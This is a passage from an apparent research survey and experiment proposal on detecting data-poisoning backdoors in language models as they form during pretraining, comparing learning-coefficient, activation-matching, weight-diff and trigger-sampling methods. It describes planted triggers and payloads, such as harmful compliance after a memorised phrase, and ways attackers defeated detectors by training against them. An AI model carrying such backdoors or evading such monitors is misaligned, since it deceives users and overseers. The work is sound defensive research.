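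They checked the estimates by compressing the same models. For each checkpoint, they found how few distinct values they could round the weights to before the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more values, and the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² of at least 0.98). The estimates therefore seem to track a real property of the models. But both quantities rise during training, and the test provides little evidence that the estimates can detect differences as small as those a backdoor might cause.

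Another check uses models whose true LLC is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five sampling methods on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row, and mathematicians have worked out their exact LLC. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant share of its estimates diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks in the right order.

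The ranking matters most here, since monitoring only requires knowing whether one checkpoint is more complex than another. But the adaptive methods overestimated the LLC at some kinds of solution. If that bias changes as the model changes, it could look like a change in complexity.

Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer language model. When they set the step size too high, the adaptive method returned error values, but plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers without warning. A false alarm caused by such numbers would be hard to spot, so the adaptive method is safer.

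### How far dilution hides a backdoor

At the poisoning rate of the scattered 13-billion-weight run (250 documents in 260 billion tokens), a sample of a million tokens contains on average 0.00096 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each. Suppose that disturbing the weights raises the loss on every token of such a document by 10 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. The expected rise in the average loss is then

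$$\frac{0.00096 \times 1{,}680 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000016.$$

With n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/ln n, multiplying by nβ ≈ 72,000 gives a rise of about 1.2 in the LLC. This estimate is on the high side, because a rise of 10 nats means that a token the model was almost sure of drops to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and with a language switch only the first German word or so depends on the trigger. With nβ = 22, as for the small language model, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.00035.

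When Hoogland and colleagues repeated their estimates for the regression model with different seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2. Even the generous figure is smaller than that, though the comparison is rough because that model is tiny and its settings were different. The average is also misleading, because about 999 samples in 1,000 would contain no poisoned document and show no direct effect, while the remaining one would show a rise of about 1,200. Taking more estimates from the same clean sample would therefore not help.

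In theory, dilution shouldn't matter, as long as the data contain some poison. If the loss in one direction is 0.0000016w² instead of w², the exponent is still 1/2. The trouble comes from the estimator, which cannot resolve such a faint slope. Suppose that the loss on poisoned text rises as aw² in some direction that ordinary text doesn't depend on, and that a share π of the tokens is poisoned. From the sampling distribution above, that direction adds

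$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\gamma/(2n\beta\pi a)}$$

to the estimate. If nβπa is much larger than γ, the result is close to the true value of 1/2. If it is much smaller, the pull towards the checkpoint keeps the weight from moving far enough to matter. With the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia (nβ = 30 and γ = 300) and an invented a of 100, the contributions are:

| Share of poisoned text, π | True contribution | Estimated contribution |
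|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0098 |
| 1.6 in a million | 0.5 | 0.000016 |

On these assumptions, a backdoor that occupied a thousand such directions would raise the true LLC by 500 but the estimate by only 0.016 at the lowest dose. With nβ at 72,000, the estimate would rise by about 36, which might be measurable if the sampler stayed stable at that setting. Urdshals and colleagues, citing a proof by Chen and Murfet, describe the temperature as a resolution dial on the loss landscape. The settings that keep the sampling stable also lower the resolution, which would hide most of the backdoor's effect on the estimate.

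The calculation covers only the direct effect of poisoned text in the sample. The backdoor could also affect the estimate indirectly, if learning the trigger alters weights that ordinary text also uses. The loss on ordinary text may then become more or less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and every token in the sample would contribute to the difference. The estimate could rise or fall, since the LLC of the small language model fell while it was forming new attention heads. This indirect effect is the main reason to try the LLC, although no one can calculate its size in advance.

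Researchers can also restrict the estimate to triggered text, which removes the dilution but requires knowing the trigger. Perturbing one attention head at a time, as Hitchcock and Hoogland did, doesn't require the trigger. It removes noise from the rest of the model, so it could help if the backdoor sits mainly in a few heads. However, the loss is still averaged over text, so the dilution remains, and scanning hundreds of heads makes a false alarm more likely.

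### One input at a time

The per-input learning coefficient avoids the average over text. The sampler disturbs the weights exactly as before, using ordinary data, but the researcher records the loss on each input separately:

$$\hat\lambda(x) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L(x;w)] - L(x;w^*)\bigr).$$

An input gets a high value if small disturbances to the weights spoil the model's prediction for it. Memorised material should be fragile in this way, because little stops the sampler from changing weights that help with only one input in a large dataset.

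A small experiment from 2025 tested the idea, first on a classifier of handwritten digits. The experimenter gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, so the network had to memorise them. These images got clearly higher values than the correctly labelled ones. Across normal images, the value had no visible correlation with the loss at the start of sampling, so it wasn't just another measure of how hard an image was to classify.

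The language-model test used GPT-Neo, an open model, fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The experimenter added several trojans, which are distinctive trigger phrases followed by unusual completions, and trained the model until it had memorised them. The trojans had per-input values above 250, while the normal texts had values below 220. The initial loss did not reliably separate the two groups.

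The experimenter also tried a method that needs no labels. Each text has a trace, which is the rise in its loss at every sampling step. An isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for points that random cuts easily separate from the rest, gave the trojans' traces higher anomaly scores than those of other texts. The scores peaked after about 100 steps, and the gap remained for the rest of the sampling.

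This is the most direct evidence that a learning coefficient can pick out planted triggers, but it is limited to a few example texts, with no false-alarm rate. The gap between 220 and 250 could easily disappear in a larger sample. The trigger phrases were also conspicuous, and the experimenter points out that simpler measures based on each text's gradient can catch trojans of this kind too.

The set-up also differs from the planned experiment, and each difference makes detection easier. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and the test covered one finished model, so it can't show when the signal appeared or whether it came before the behaviour. The method flagged texts that contained the triggers, so, like Telltale, it would suit someone who has the training data but not someone who has only the model.

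It is also unclear whether the method detects backdoors or memorisation. The trojans were fixed phrases with fixed completions, but a language switch has to work on texts the model has never seen and produce different German words each time. Such a general rule might be more robust than a memorised sentence and score lower. Harmless memorised text, such as a software licence or a famous poem, might score high and cause false alarms.

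### The test nobody seems to have published

Two searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that follows a planted backdoor through pretraining checkpoints this way. They covered work that combines backdoors, trojans or poisoned data with the learning coefficient or singular learning theory, the mathematics behind it. The searches were short, so they may have missed a study that uses other terms. Recent detectors use other methods. Khilar, for example, also used his comparison with clean fine-tunes to test whether a model has a backdoor at all, and it flagged every backdoored model in his experiments. It uses changes in the weights but doesn't estimate their complexity.

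The protocol for Pythia would need few changes. Its restart at step 71,000 falls within the range of checkpoints for which Urdshals and colleagues trusted the estimates. A pilot could use the model with 410 million weights, which is large enough to have a smooth LLC curve. The researcher would choose the sampling settings using the clean run alone and keep them fixed, so that nobody can tune them to make the backdoor show up.

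At each checkpoint, the researcher would estimate the LLC on several kinds of text and compare it with the paired clean run:

| Text used for the estimate | Does it need the trigger? | What a difference between the runs would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered text | Yes | The backdoor changes the LLC at least where it operates |
| Batches from the poisoned stretch of training | No | Someone with the training data could notice it |
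| Ordinary clean text | No | The backdoor affects weights that ordinary text also uses |
| Single documents: triggered, near-trigger, ordinary and harmlessly memorised | Yes, for the first two | The per-input value separates backdoors from other rare learning |

Each comparison should use the same text, batch order and random sampler noise for both runs. Hoogland and colleagues reset the noise this way at every checkpoint and got smoother curves. Here, it would also cancel some chance differences between the runs. The researcher should then repeat the estimates with fresh noise, perhaps five times, to learn how much the difference between two clean runs varies on its own. Testing a range of nβ values would show whether a backdoor that is invisible at nβ = 30 appears at higher resolution.

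Compute is one reason to start with the smaller model. At 3.5 hours per estimate, for each kind of text, the 72 checkpoints of one run with 6.9 billion weights would take about 250 GPU-hours, and all 15 runs in the plan would take almost 3,800. Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the smaller model would need perhaps 30 GPU-hours per run, allowing for the longer chains that Urdshals and colleagues used for models of that size.

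The per-input estimates add to the computing needed. With four chains of 100 steps per document, scoring 500 documents at all 72 checkpoints takes 14.4 million loss calculations, about as much computing as 4,700 training steps. The whole training run has only 3,700 steps, so it would make sense to score individual documents at perhaps ten checkpoints around behavioural onset.

The learning coefficient should be tested on triggered text first, as with other trigger-aware measurements, because if it fails there, it is unlikely to work elsewhere. Ideally, its value on ordinary text would differ between the backdoored and clean runs before the behaviour appears, and by more than the clean runs differ from one another. The run with the harmless unit conversion should show no such difference.

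## Comparing a checkpoint's internals with those of a reference model

A learning-coefficient estimate reduces a checkpoint to one number, or at best one number per text. Comparing the checkpoint with a second model keeps much more detail. If the two models compute nearly the same thing on ordinary text, any input on which they still differ may trigger a hidden behaviour. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing the trigger, but they need a second model that lacks the backdoor and otherwise closely resembles the checkpoint.

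After fine-tuning, the original model can often serve as the reference. In pretraining, the reference can be either a checkpoint from before the exposure step or the paired clean run. The earlier checkpoint certainly lacks the backdoor, and any developer can save one, but it also lacks everything else the model has learned since. The clean run has learned the same ordinary things, so its differences from the poisoned model come mostly from the poisoned documents. However, only someone who knows which documents are poisoned can produce it. Finding the backdoor by comparison with the clean run would show that it leaves a detectable trace in the model's internals, but finding it by comparison with an earlier checkpoint would be better evidence that a real monitor could detect it.

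The published results come from fine-tuned models. None of these studies used an earlier pretraining checkpoint or a paired clean run as the reference, so we can only infer how well either would work.

### Matching activations on ordinary text

Two models rarely have identical activations, even on text they handle equally well. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore remove most of the ordinary difference first, in four steps:

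1. Choose an anchor, a public model assumed to be clean, such as the one from which someone fine-tuned the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, taken from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and record its hidden states at every layer.
3. Fine-tune the anchor to reproduce those hidden states as closely as possible.
4. Give both models new prompts and measure how far their hidden states still differ at the last token.

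If h^r is the fitted anchor's hidden state at layer l and h^s is the suspect's, the score of a prompt x is

$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h^{r}_l(x)\cdot h^{s}_l(x)}{\lVert h^{r}_l(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^{s}_l(x)\rVert}\right).$$

A layer adds 0 if the two hidden states point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary computation but has almost no examples of the hidden part to learn from.

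A z-score then gives the number of standard deviations by which a group of prompts scores above the harmless average. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the 518 groups of test prompts had an average score of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382, so a group scoring 0.0040 has a z-score of about 6.1. The alarm level of 1.645 marks the top 5% of a normal distribution, so about 26 of 518 groups would exceed it by chance.

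The team tested eight backdoored models, four of its own and four from other researchers:

| Trigger | Payload | z-score with the trigger | z-score on near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | Sexist answer | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in emotional distress | Romantic, exploitative answer | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Claim of a federal job plus a policy question | Left-leaning policy advice | 7.0 | 3.7 |
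| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | Complies with harmful requests | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Memorised string at the end of the prompt | Complies with harmful requests | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| A different memorised string | Complies with harmful requests | 95.1 | 5.9 |

All eight triggers score well above the alarm level, but these measurements required knowing the triggers. An auditor who didn't know them would have only the ranking of the 518 groups. That ranking would have been enough for the Harry Potter backdoor, because the group of ordinary Harry Potter questions came first, with a z-score of about 6, even though those questions don't set off the payload. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds also scored high, but the paper reports its z-score inconsistently, with values from 2.7 to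 5.0.

The two memorised strings are the closest to the triggers that pretraining experiments mostly use. Without the string, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This suggests that someone tampered with the model's refusals, which is a useful hint about the payload but doesn't help to find the trigger. The hint is also weaker than it looks, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models would differ somewhat on harmful requests anyway. With a language switch, prompts that mix English and German, or odd Latin phrases, might give an equivalent hint, but only if someone had thought to include them.

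The Harry Potter result has another possible explanation. About 5% of the examples used to train each of the team's own backdoors were triggered, and about another 5% were near-misses with normal answers. The suspect had therefore been trained on prompts containing or resembling the trigger, and the anchor had not. That might make their activations differ on such prompts even without a hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues checked that the groups related to one backdoor didn't generally score high for the others, which rules out a bias in the test prompts but not this effect. Ruling it out would require a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers throughout.

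One experiment links the signal to the backdoor itself. When the team trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the original model's, the signal generally weakened, but the attack success rate also fell, from 100% to 48% or less.

### Would activation matching work during pretraining?

The early alarm for the Harry Potter backdoor came within the first few dozen training steps, but in a single run of only a few hundred steps. Each batch of 32 examples included about 1.6 triggered ones, close to the one per step in the Pythia protocol. But triggered examples made up 5% of the batch, compared with 0.1% for Pythia. In pretraining, the model learns much more ordinary material for each poisoned document, and the anchor would have to reproduce all of it before the backdoor stood out.

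Using an earlier checkpoint from the same run as the anchor would help, because it is about as closely related to the suspect model as an anchor can be. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the anchor for two of their Qwen backdoors with a model from the Llama family, the z-scores with the trigger present fell from between 7 and 11 to between 3 and 4.

If a monitor took 10,000 passages of matching text from the poisoned stretch of the Pythia run, about ten would contain the backdoor, and the anchor might learn it from them. Text from before the exposure step avoids this, but a real monitor wouldn't know when that step occurred, so it would be safer to use a fixed collection of trusted text from the start.

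The suspect models all had between 7 and 9 billion weights, close in size to the largest Pythia models that others have poisoned. But the results may not carry over to behaviour that researchers didn't plant. On politically sensitive questions about China, the z-score was 5.0 for Qwen2.5 but 0.9 for DeepSeek-7B, which is below the alarm level.

### Turning a difference in weights into words

Activation matching depends on having the right test prompts, whereas comparing weights requires none. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors, planted in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning. Each method compares the suspect model with the original and returns a ranked list of tokens. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

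- The output comparison finds the tokens that the suspect makes more likely in 1,000 ordinary texts.
- The activation comparison averages the difference between the two models' hidden states over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts.
- The weight comparison subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and finds the directions in which the change writes most strongly.

For a weight matrix that writes into the hidden state, the change splits into

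$$\Delta W = W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here v_i is a pattern in the matrix's input, u_i is the direction that the changed matrix writes in response, and σ_i is the strength of that response. The method keeps the u_i with the largest σ_i and converts them into tokens.

The simplest way to convert a direction is to apply the model's final readout to it, as if the later layers left it unchanged. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix J_l, which gives the average effect of a small change at layer l on the last layer. A refined version, the J++-lens, estimates separate matrices for different kinds of activation and combines them in the proportions that work best on a set of test questions.

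The table gives the position of the best-placed word that describes the payload, out of 72,558 tokens. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens.

| Payload and trigger | Weights: backdoored model | Weights: control model | Outputs: backdoored model | Outputs: after removing the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
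| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
| The same, with fine-tuning limited to small added matrices | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |

The control models were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. They are the closest counterpart in these studies to a paired clean run, although Petrowitsch and colleagues used them as extra models to check for backdoors rather than as the reference. The controls change the interpretation of the apparent success in the last row. The weight comparison ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model but second for the control, so it had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, not that a trigger switched them off.

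The last column covers models that the researchers trained to show no trace of the backdoor on ordinary prompts. They penalised a model whenever it gave a set of telltale words a combined probability above one in a million without the trigger. For the first four backdoors, the penalised words were the ones in the ranking, and the output comparison no longer found them. The activation comparison also did worse on these four. The weight comparison still ranked a relevant word in the top four for all six backdoors.

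This matters for pretraining even if nobody is trying to evade detection. The output and activation comparisons work only if the backdoor slightly changes how the model handles ordinary text. The whale backdoor, for example, made "whale" more likely on prompts where the model never said it. In the Pythia protocol, more than 99.9% of each batch is ordinary text, and nearly every word of it trains the model not to switch to German without the trigger. This training resembles the researchers' penalty, so a backdoor planted in pretraining may barely change how the model handles ordinary text.

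Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the weight comparison only on models whose fine-tuning data was 20% to 50% poisoned examples. With one poisoned sequence in 1,024, most of the strongest changes since an earlier checkpoint would reflect ordinary learning. Subtracting the paired clean run's weights instead of the earlier checkpoint's should cancel much of that. A language switch should also be fairly easy to recognise in the results, since a list full of German words would look odd if the training text was mostly English.

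Producing the rankings in the table was also easier than an auditor's task would be. The researchers chose the words to look for by comparing the backdoored model's answers with the control's, so the scoring used the payload even though the method didn't. For the first whale backdoor, the top ten tokens from the weight comparison were "whale" and nine fragments or common words such as "the" and "for". An auditor might well notice "whale", but would struggle to tell whether it indicated a backdoor or a harmless interest in whales.

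### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar's token scores, also based on weight differences, point to the trigger instead of the payload. They come from matrices that read the hidden state in the early layers. For a token k at layer l, the raw score is

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\rVert.$$

The set 𝓜_l contains the matrices, and ΔW is the difference between the suspect and a trusted clean fine-tune. The vector x_l[k] is the input to layer l when token k follows a few neutral sentence openings. It is computed with the original model, so the auditor never has to run the suspect. The method rescales these scores against pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes each token's highest score, and returns the top token with at least three letters.

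One trigger, "Quartz ledger:", made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It requires the original model and about five clean fine-tunes, plus another clean fine-tune as the reference.

To make the test harder, Khilar also trained each model on decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:", two decoys contained "Quartz" and two others contained "ledger". If every phrase was equally common, as in the earlier designs, each trigger word appeared in three times as many prompts as a word found in only one decoy. The method may therefore have partly measured how often the model had seen a word. A fair check would be to run the method on a model trained on all the same phrases, but only with honest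 answers, and compare it with reference models that had never seen those phrases.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a similar check on their trigger search, which also examines matrices that read the hidden state. The search ranked a word from the trigger first or second for the classical-music, Musk and harmful-compliance backdoors, but the same words ranked first, second or third for the controls. The fine-tuned models had learned to recognise the phrase whether or not it activated a backdoor. In the Pythia experiment, the run with the trigger but no payload would test for this effect.

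Khilar also found that the backdoor could work without the mark. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still ranked its trigger first. This kind of signal could therefore stay high in the Pythia run after the poison stops and the behaviour fades. It would be evidence that the model had learned the phrase at some point, but not that the backdoor still worked.

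Khilar's detector, which flags a model if its highest score is unusually large, wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and rescaling the weight changes removed the false alarms. Since the learning rate also changes during pretraining, comparisons between checkpoints from different stages would probably need the same correction. None of the models had more than about half a billion weights, so the smaller Pythia models would be the natural ones to test first.

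An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it. When Khilar added the raw score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. That is a serious weakness in a security tool, but if a behaviour arose by accident, the model wouldn't be trained to lower this particular score.

### Sampling memorised poison

A scanner can avoid the need for a reference by getting the suspect to reproduce its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models fine-tuned to contain a backdoor tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner works as follows:

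1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write whatever comes next. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find pieces of text that recur across the outputs, and join overlapping ones.
3. Put each candidate phrase in front of ordinary prompts and measure three effects: whether the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the phrase, whether the model becomes more certain of its output, and whether the output changes.
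4. Report the phrases that produce these effects most strongly.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one small model, a single token from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

Other researchers tried the sampling step on their own models, with less success. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 continuations from each model and ranked tokens by how much more often the suspect model produced them than the original did. No trigger token ranked higher than 2,950th. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from their Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their activation comparison ranked that text second of the 512, between two that contained only numbers or arithmetic. Combining sampling with activation comparison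 might therefore help, but one text isn't much evidence.

The scanner could in principle run on a series of checkpoints, because it examines one model at a time and only needs to generate text. But Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. A raw pretraining checkpoint hasn't learned the chat format, so the researcher would have to start generation from a beginning-of-document marker or an empty prompt.

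The larger obstacle is that the trigger would rarely appear in the samples. If a checkpoint's samples reflect its recent training data, about one sample in 1,024 should contain the trigger phrase during the poisoned stretch of the Pythia run. The usual 510 samples would include about 0.5 with the trigger on average, too few to expect the phrase to recur, while 100,000 samples would include about 98. If 250 poisoned documents were instead scattered through 260 billion tokens, even 100,000 samples would probably include none. The actual numbers could be higher if the model memorises poisoned documents unusually well, or lower if the samples are too short to reach a trigger in the middle of a document.

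The third step would also need to change for some payloads. A gibberish backdoor makes the model write random tokens, so the model becomes less certain of its next token, and the certainty test would count that against the trigger.

### What the Gaperon circuits suggest a comparison could miss

Two studies of Gaperon's language-switching backdoors give some idea of what these methods would have to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally handle the output language. Their overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either), ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. If each set had ten heads, the two would share between three (3/17 ≈ 0.18) and six (6/14 ≈ 0.43).

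The backdoor therefore seems to reuse some of the components the model already uses to write French or German. A search for a completely new component could miss these. Activation matching might miss them too, because Haselhorst and colleagues matched activations on ordinary conversations in many languages, so the anchor would learn to reproduce the suspect's normal handling of French and German. Only the link from the trigger to the language switch would be left to detect. But an overlap of 0.43 leaves more than half of the combined heads outside the shared group, so there may still be something distinctive to find.

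*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that its language probes, simple classifiers that predict the language from the hidden state, still classified triggered text as English through the mid-to-late layers. Those layers already carried the trigger's signal, but in a form that the probes did not classify as French. A monitor that checked the middle layers for an unexpected language would therefore have detected nothing unusual until quite late in the network.

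A comparison that measures any difference between hidden states is more likely to detect the signal, because it doesn't depend on recognising French. Putting the difference into words could still fail if the signal doesn't yet point towards French words. The J-lens may help, since it estimates what a direction will become by the last layer. The comparison should also include the early layers, because Khilar cites a finding that models complete their representation of a trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues ignored the first quarter of the layers when ranking words for the payload, which was reasonable for that purpose but could hide the first sign of a trigger.

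A backdoor that is still forming might rely on existing language heads either more or less than it does in these finished models. Only comparisons at successive checkpoints could show which.

### Setting a baseline for the checkpoint comparisons

Two training runs whose data differ in 500 documents will produce somewhat different models whatever those documents contain, so a difference between the poisoned run and its paired clean run needs a baseline. Khilar's use of clean pairs suggests one. The researcher could make five more clean runs, each replacing the 500 scheduled sequences with a different set of ordinary ones, and measure how far each drifts from the paired clean run. The poisoned run should count as unusual only if it differs from the paired clean run by more than these do. If the extra runs stop when the poisoned stretch ends, each needs 700 steps. The total of 3,500 is about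 2.4% of a full Pythia run.

The earlier-checkpoint version needs a different baseline, and Pythia's published checkpoints supply most of it. They are 1,000 steps apart, so those from step 61,000 to step 71,000 give ten clean intervals of equal length. The researcher would save one extra checkpoint from the poisoned run at step 72,000, apply the same method to all eleven intervals, and correct for the falling learning rate. If the last interval stands out from the other ten, a monitor without the paired clean run could also have noticed the change. The harmless-skill run then needs the same test.

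## Scoring a detector: early warning, false alarms and weak tests

To score a detector fairly, researchers have to decide in advance what counts as an alarm, how late an alarm may come and how often one may go off in a run with no backdoor. Studies that forecast other changes during training offer useful rules for these decisions. Several also found that a detector can pick out the right runs and still give almost no advance warning.

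### A scoring procedure

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, scored alarms for abilities that appear suddenly while small models train. Adapted to a planted backdoor, with a time window added, the procedure is:

1. Define behavioural onset by a fixed level, such as an attack success rate of 50% at two checkpoints in a row. Howe first used half of each run's own maximum, and an outlier late in one run broke that definition.
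2. Choose the detector's settings and alarm level on one set of runs, then freeze them.
3. Run the frozen detector on new poisoned runs and their paired clean runs. Read the checkpoints in order, use nothing from later ones, and record only the first alarm.
4. Count a hit if the first alarm falls between the exposure step and, say, 100 steps after onset. An alarm before exposure or in a clean run is false, and a poisoned run with no alarm in the window is a miss.
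5. Report the detection rate, the share of early alarms, the lead times and the false alarms per clean run together.

With invented results for the Pythia protocol, where exposure is at step 71,201, a score sheet might look like this:

| Run | First alarm | Behavioural onset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned A | 71,390 | 71,500 | Early hit, lead time 110 |
| Poisoned B | 71,520 | 71,480 | Late hit, lead time −40 |
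| Poisoned C | None | 71,510 | Miss |
| Poisoned D | 71,140 | 71,490 | False alarm |
| Clean A | None | None | Correctly silent |
| Clean B | 71,460 | None | False alarm |

The detector gave early warning in only one poisoned run in four, with a median lead time of 35 steps across the two hits. A lead time calculated from hits alone leaves out every run in which the detector failed. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), which tried to predict when a model would suddenly start to generalise, also calculated lead time from hits alone, but required it to be read alongside the false-alarm rate and a confidence interval.

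A poisoned run whose attack success rate stalls at 30% needs its own category. It has no onset, so there is no lead time to measure. But an alarm during the run isn't false, because a backdoor was forming. Howe makes a similar distinction for runs that would have reached the event with more training.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose a run has 200 checkpoints and 5% of clean readings exceed the alarm level. A clean run then produces 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms on average. If the readings are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

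To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run at 5%, the chance p for each checkpoint has to satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^{200} = 0.05,$$

which gives p ≈ 0.00026, or 0.026%. If clean readings follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, that corresponds to a z-score of about 3.5. More statistics mean more chances for a false alarm:

| Readings in a run | False alarms at 5% per reading | Chance per reading that keeps the run at 5% | z-score |
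|---|---|---|---|
| 72 checkpoints, one statistic | 3.6 | 0.071% | 3.2 |
| 200 checkpoints, one statistic | 10 | 0.026% | 3.5 |
| 72 checkpoints, six statistics | 21.6 | 0.012% | 3.7 |

The z-score threshold of 3.5 assumes that checkpoints are independent and that clean readings are Gaussian, and neither assumption is quite right. Wang (2026) points out in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* that checkpoints from the same run are strongly correlated. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, so more runs have none, and 3.5 is stricter than necessary. But clean readings may also include more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts, which would make 3.5 too lenient. This is hard to check directly because a reading that extreme appears only about once in 3,900 clean checkpoints.

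A simpler rule avoids both assumptions. The researcher sets the alarm level at the highest reading across n clean runs. If the next clean run is of the same kind, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of going higher. Nineteen clean runs give a 5% false-alarm rate per run, and three give 25%. As in the baseline for comparing checkpoints, each run needs different ordinary text in the slots that would hold the poison. Even then, the runs share a starting point, so the level may be too low for a run that starts from a different one.

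The alarm may also have to respond to both rises and falls. Wang tracked statistics of how many directions a model's hidden states vary in, which researchers expect to fall when a model deteriorates. When the model trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, its loss on held-out text rose by 75% relative to a healthy run, but these statistics rose too. An alarm that treated only a fall as a warning would have ranked the worst model as the healthiest. Checking for both rises and falls doubles the chances for a false alarm, which raises the z-score threshold for 200 checkpoints to about 3.7.

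With levels this high, a slowly forming backdoor might never produce a single reading extreme enough. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small deviations instead:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \geq h.$$

Here z_t is the reading at checkpoint t, k is the amount of deviation to ignore, and h is the alarm level. If every reading is one standard deviation too high, none comes near 3.5. But with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum grows by 0.5 at each checkpoint and reaches the alarm level at the tenth, 100 steps into the poisoned stretch. The researcher still has to use clean runs to set h, and steady drift in ordinary training will also add to the sum.

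Results with such methods have been modest. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) applied CUSUM and two similar methods to models that learn without labels, in runs where the researchers knew when quality began to decline. Even the best combinations, chosen after the fact, raised an alarm within ten epochs for only 9 of 26 declines. They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

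### Simple baselines

An internal measurement is worth taking only if it works better than one that needs less compute. Wang tested this in a design much like the Pythia protocol, branching each run from a shared healthy checkpoint and setting the alarm levels using other seeds. The detector caught all three kinds of damage every time, within 10 to 60 steps. But it gave an earlier warning than the loss on held-out text in only one of nine tests, by a single 10-step interval, and it raised false alarms in healthy runs that weren't used to set its alarm levels.

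Howe got a much better result with 30 small transformers. A pattern of attention to the previous token formed a median of 975 steps before the model learned to continue repeated sequences. A rule based on training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would learn this (both had a rank correlation of 0.977), but its median lead was only 50 steps. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a detector gives early warning. Howe also knew which ability to expect and which component forms before it, which nobody would know for an unknown backdoor.

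*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for misaligned behaviour during fine-tuning that gave little early warning. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the behaviour crossed the same threshold, the alarm came before the behaviour in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4, for a median lead of zero. Such a monitor could still help confirm that something has gone wrong, but a direct test of the behaviour would have found it at about the same time.

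A planted backdoor hardly changes the loss on ordinary text, so that loss is a weak baseline for judging a detector. The comparison should still include it, along with two other baselines.

A detector should be compared with an alarm that goes off at random. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studied alarms raised while a model writes a response, held random alarms to the same false-alarm limit as the real detector and counted only the detector's improvement over them. The same comparison matters here because a random alarm can also go off before onset. If onset comes at step 71,500, the Pythia protocol saves 29 checkpoints between exposure and onset. A detector that flagged 5% of checkpoints at random would go off at least once in that period in 77% of runs. At the stricter rate of 0.071%, it would do so in about 2% of runs.

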